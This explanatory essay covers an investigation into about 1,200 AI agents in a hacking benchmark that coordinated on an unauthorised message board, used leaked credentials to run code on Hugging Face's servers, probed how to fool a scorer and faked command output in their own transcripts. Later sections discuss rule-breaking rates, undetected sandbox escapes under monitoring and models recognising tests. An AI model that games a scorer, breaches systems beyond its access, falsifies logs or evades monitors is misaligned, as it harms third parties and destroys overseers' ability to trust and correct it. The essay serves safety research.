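It was probably right about the task. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper and assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. An auditor could not have predicted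 this behavior from reading all of OpenAI's scoring code.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

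### What the records contained

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

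OpenAI arrived at the figure of about 1,200 communicating agents by searching its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address. The address appeared in 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in all. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found a certain or likely author for 99, which means that up to 4.7% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the set (at 95% confidence). The count is therefore reliable for the main board, but it leaves out any agents that used only other channels.

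For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about Hugging Face, searched that set for their authors, and found only three. They reported the gap, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with the larger set.

The figure of about 700 attackers depends more on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and marked agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by looking for exposed credentials. A stricter definition would give a lower number. Sol also made mistakes, and an early search for deception missed the faked records described below. Sol was an awkward choice for this task because about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they might not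 have noticed if Sol had lied to them.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they had faked the output of a command, and some transcripts show one command when the computer ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Stuxnet also misled engineers about the state of their plant, but analysts had the file and could read the code responsible. In this case, the investigators had to rely largely on records that the agents had been trying to falsify.

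### How firmly anyone can state a motive

In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the motive as stealing solutions to a benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to care more about how the scorer worked. An AI agent had tagged the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour:

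| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are nearly the same for the top two reasons, so the conclusion depends on a further step, in which the AI agent chose one main motive for each transcript. It chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Wijk also told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents'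 reasoning. There is therefore good evidence that nearly all these agents mentioned the scorer, but weaker evidence that it mattered more to them than the answers.

The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, and Stuxnet's analysts had nothing like that. However, a chain of thought contains only the reasons an agent writes down, which may not be what caused its behaviour. The investigators searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none, although many were falsifying their actions. This gives some reason to take the written reasoning at face value.

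Other tests give more reason for caution. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how five models cheated in hacking exercises. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost nothing about the step that broke the rules. When the institute asked them afterwards, they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time.

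### What the logs leave open

An analyst can predict that fast16 will normally not install itself on a machine that has one of its listed security products. The OpenAI transcripts also contain refusals, but they don't show a rule that produced them. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found on a hacked system. A third agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the second agent dropped it.

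These refusals are weak evidence of what another copy of the same model would do, and a different agent might have approved the email. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The logs support a rough forecast. Agents had repeatedly set up unauthorised message boards since May, so similar agents with impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service would probably do it again. But the logs don't show what the agents would have done in situations that never arose, for example whether they would have deleted Hugging Face's data if that had helped them. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour.

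OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the investigators could not query it. They therefore could not run it again with one thing changed, as a malware analyst does by resetting a computer's clock. For example, they could not give it only solvable tasks or remove the message board. They were like an analyst who has detailed logs from infected machines but no copy of the malware.

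Commenters on a forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to this, and to OpenAI's power to choose the dates and redact the text. One argued that nobody should call the investigation independent. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that in some editorial decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

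### Counting how often a model leaves its limits

Laboratories can't read a rule inside a learned model, so they run the model many times and count how often it goes out of bounds. AISI's July study ran each of five models 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules most often, in 67 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. With 475 runs, the figure for GPT-5.4 has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way from chance alone. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is therefore probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules in 12.6% of runs, could easily be due to chance.

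Anthropic reported a larger change in November. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the newer model crosses that boundary far less often under those conditions.

It is much weaker evidence about any particular agent in use. A real sandbox may be stronger than Anthropic's, which would lower the rate, or the agent may meet more obstacles in its work, which could raise it. During AISI's study, one model tried to reach the institute's own systems during a task that the testers had accidentally made unsolvable. OpenAI's hundredfold difference between a research set-up and a released product suggests that the rate can also change with the surrounding software.

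At the 3.1% rate in Anthropic's scenarios, a company that ran 10,000 similar ones should expect about 310 crossings. That average is right as long as each run has the same chance of a crossing, but agents that can communicate may change each other's chances. At Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers. Within hours the share was above 90%. A test that runs agents one at a time would miss this effect.

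It also matters what the percentage counts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe AISI's tests of how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent. In one of them, researchers had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try:

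```
36% of runs attempted × 45% successful = about 16% of all runs
```

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The test mainly measures what the model can do when someone asks it to escape, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's 3.1%.

### When a model recognises the test

Both kinds of test rely on a model behaving in a test much as it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be too low.

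An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's scenarios, which were a different test. The 3.1% would then be compatible with anything between these extremes:

```
suspicion makes no difference:     3.1% in all runs
a suspicious model never crosses:  3.1% / 4% = 77.5% in the other runs
```

Researchers can narrow this range by comparing the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But only about 40 of 1,000 runs would contain no mention of a test. If the model never went out of bounds in those 40, the true rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as 7%. The model might also recognise a test without writing about it. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers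 believe.

Test recognition also complicates comparisons between models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did. Some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better test recognition, but the published rates alone do not show how much.

Still, a model that suspects it is being tested may not behave well because of it. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in an evaluation and wrote about the scorer constantly, and this helped drive the attack instead of preventing it. A bad result can therefore be informative even when the model knows about the test, although a model might also take more liberties if it thinks nothing in the test is real.

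Good results lose more of their value, but not all of it. A model that stays within its limits in a test it recognises has at least shown that it can identify those limits and work inside them. To learn whether it does so when it doesn't think it is being tested, developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, which Anthropic says it is trying to do. They can also check the logs of agents in normal use for the same violations. If Mythos 5.2 crossed boundaries much more often in normal use than in comparable tests, that would be a strong sign that the tests had understated the problem.
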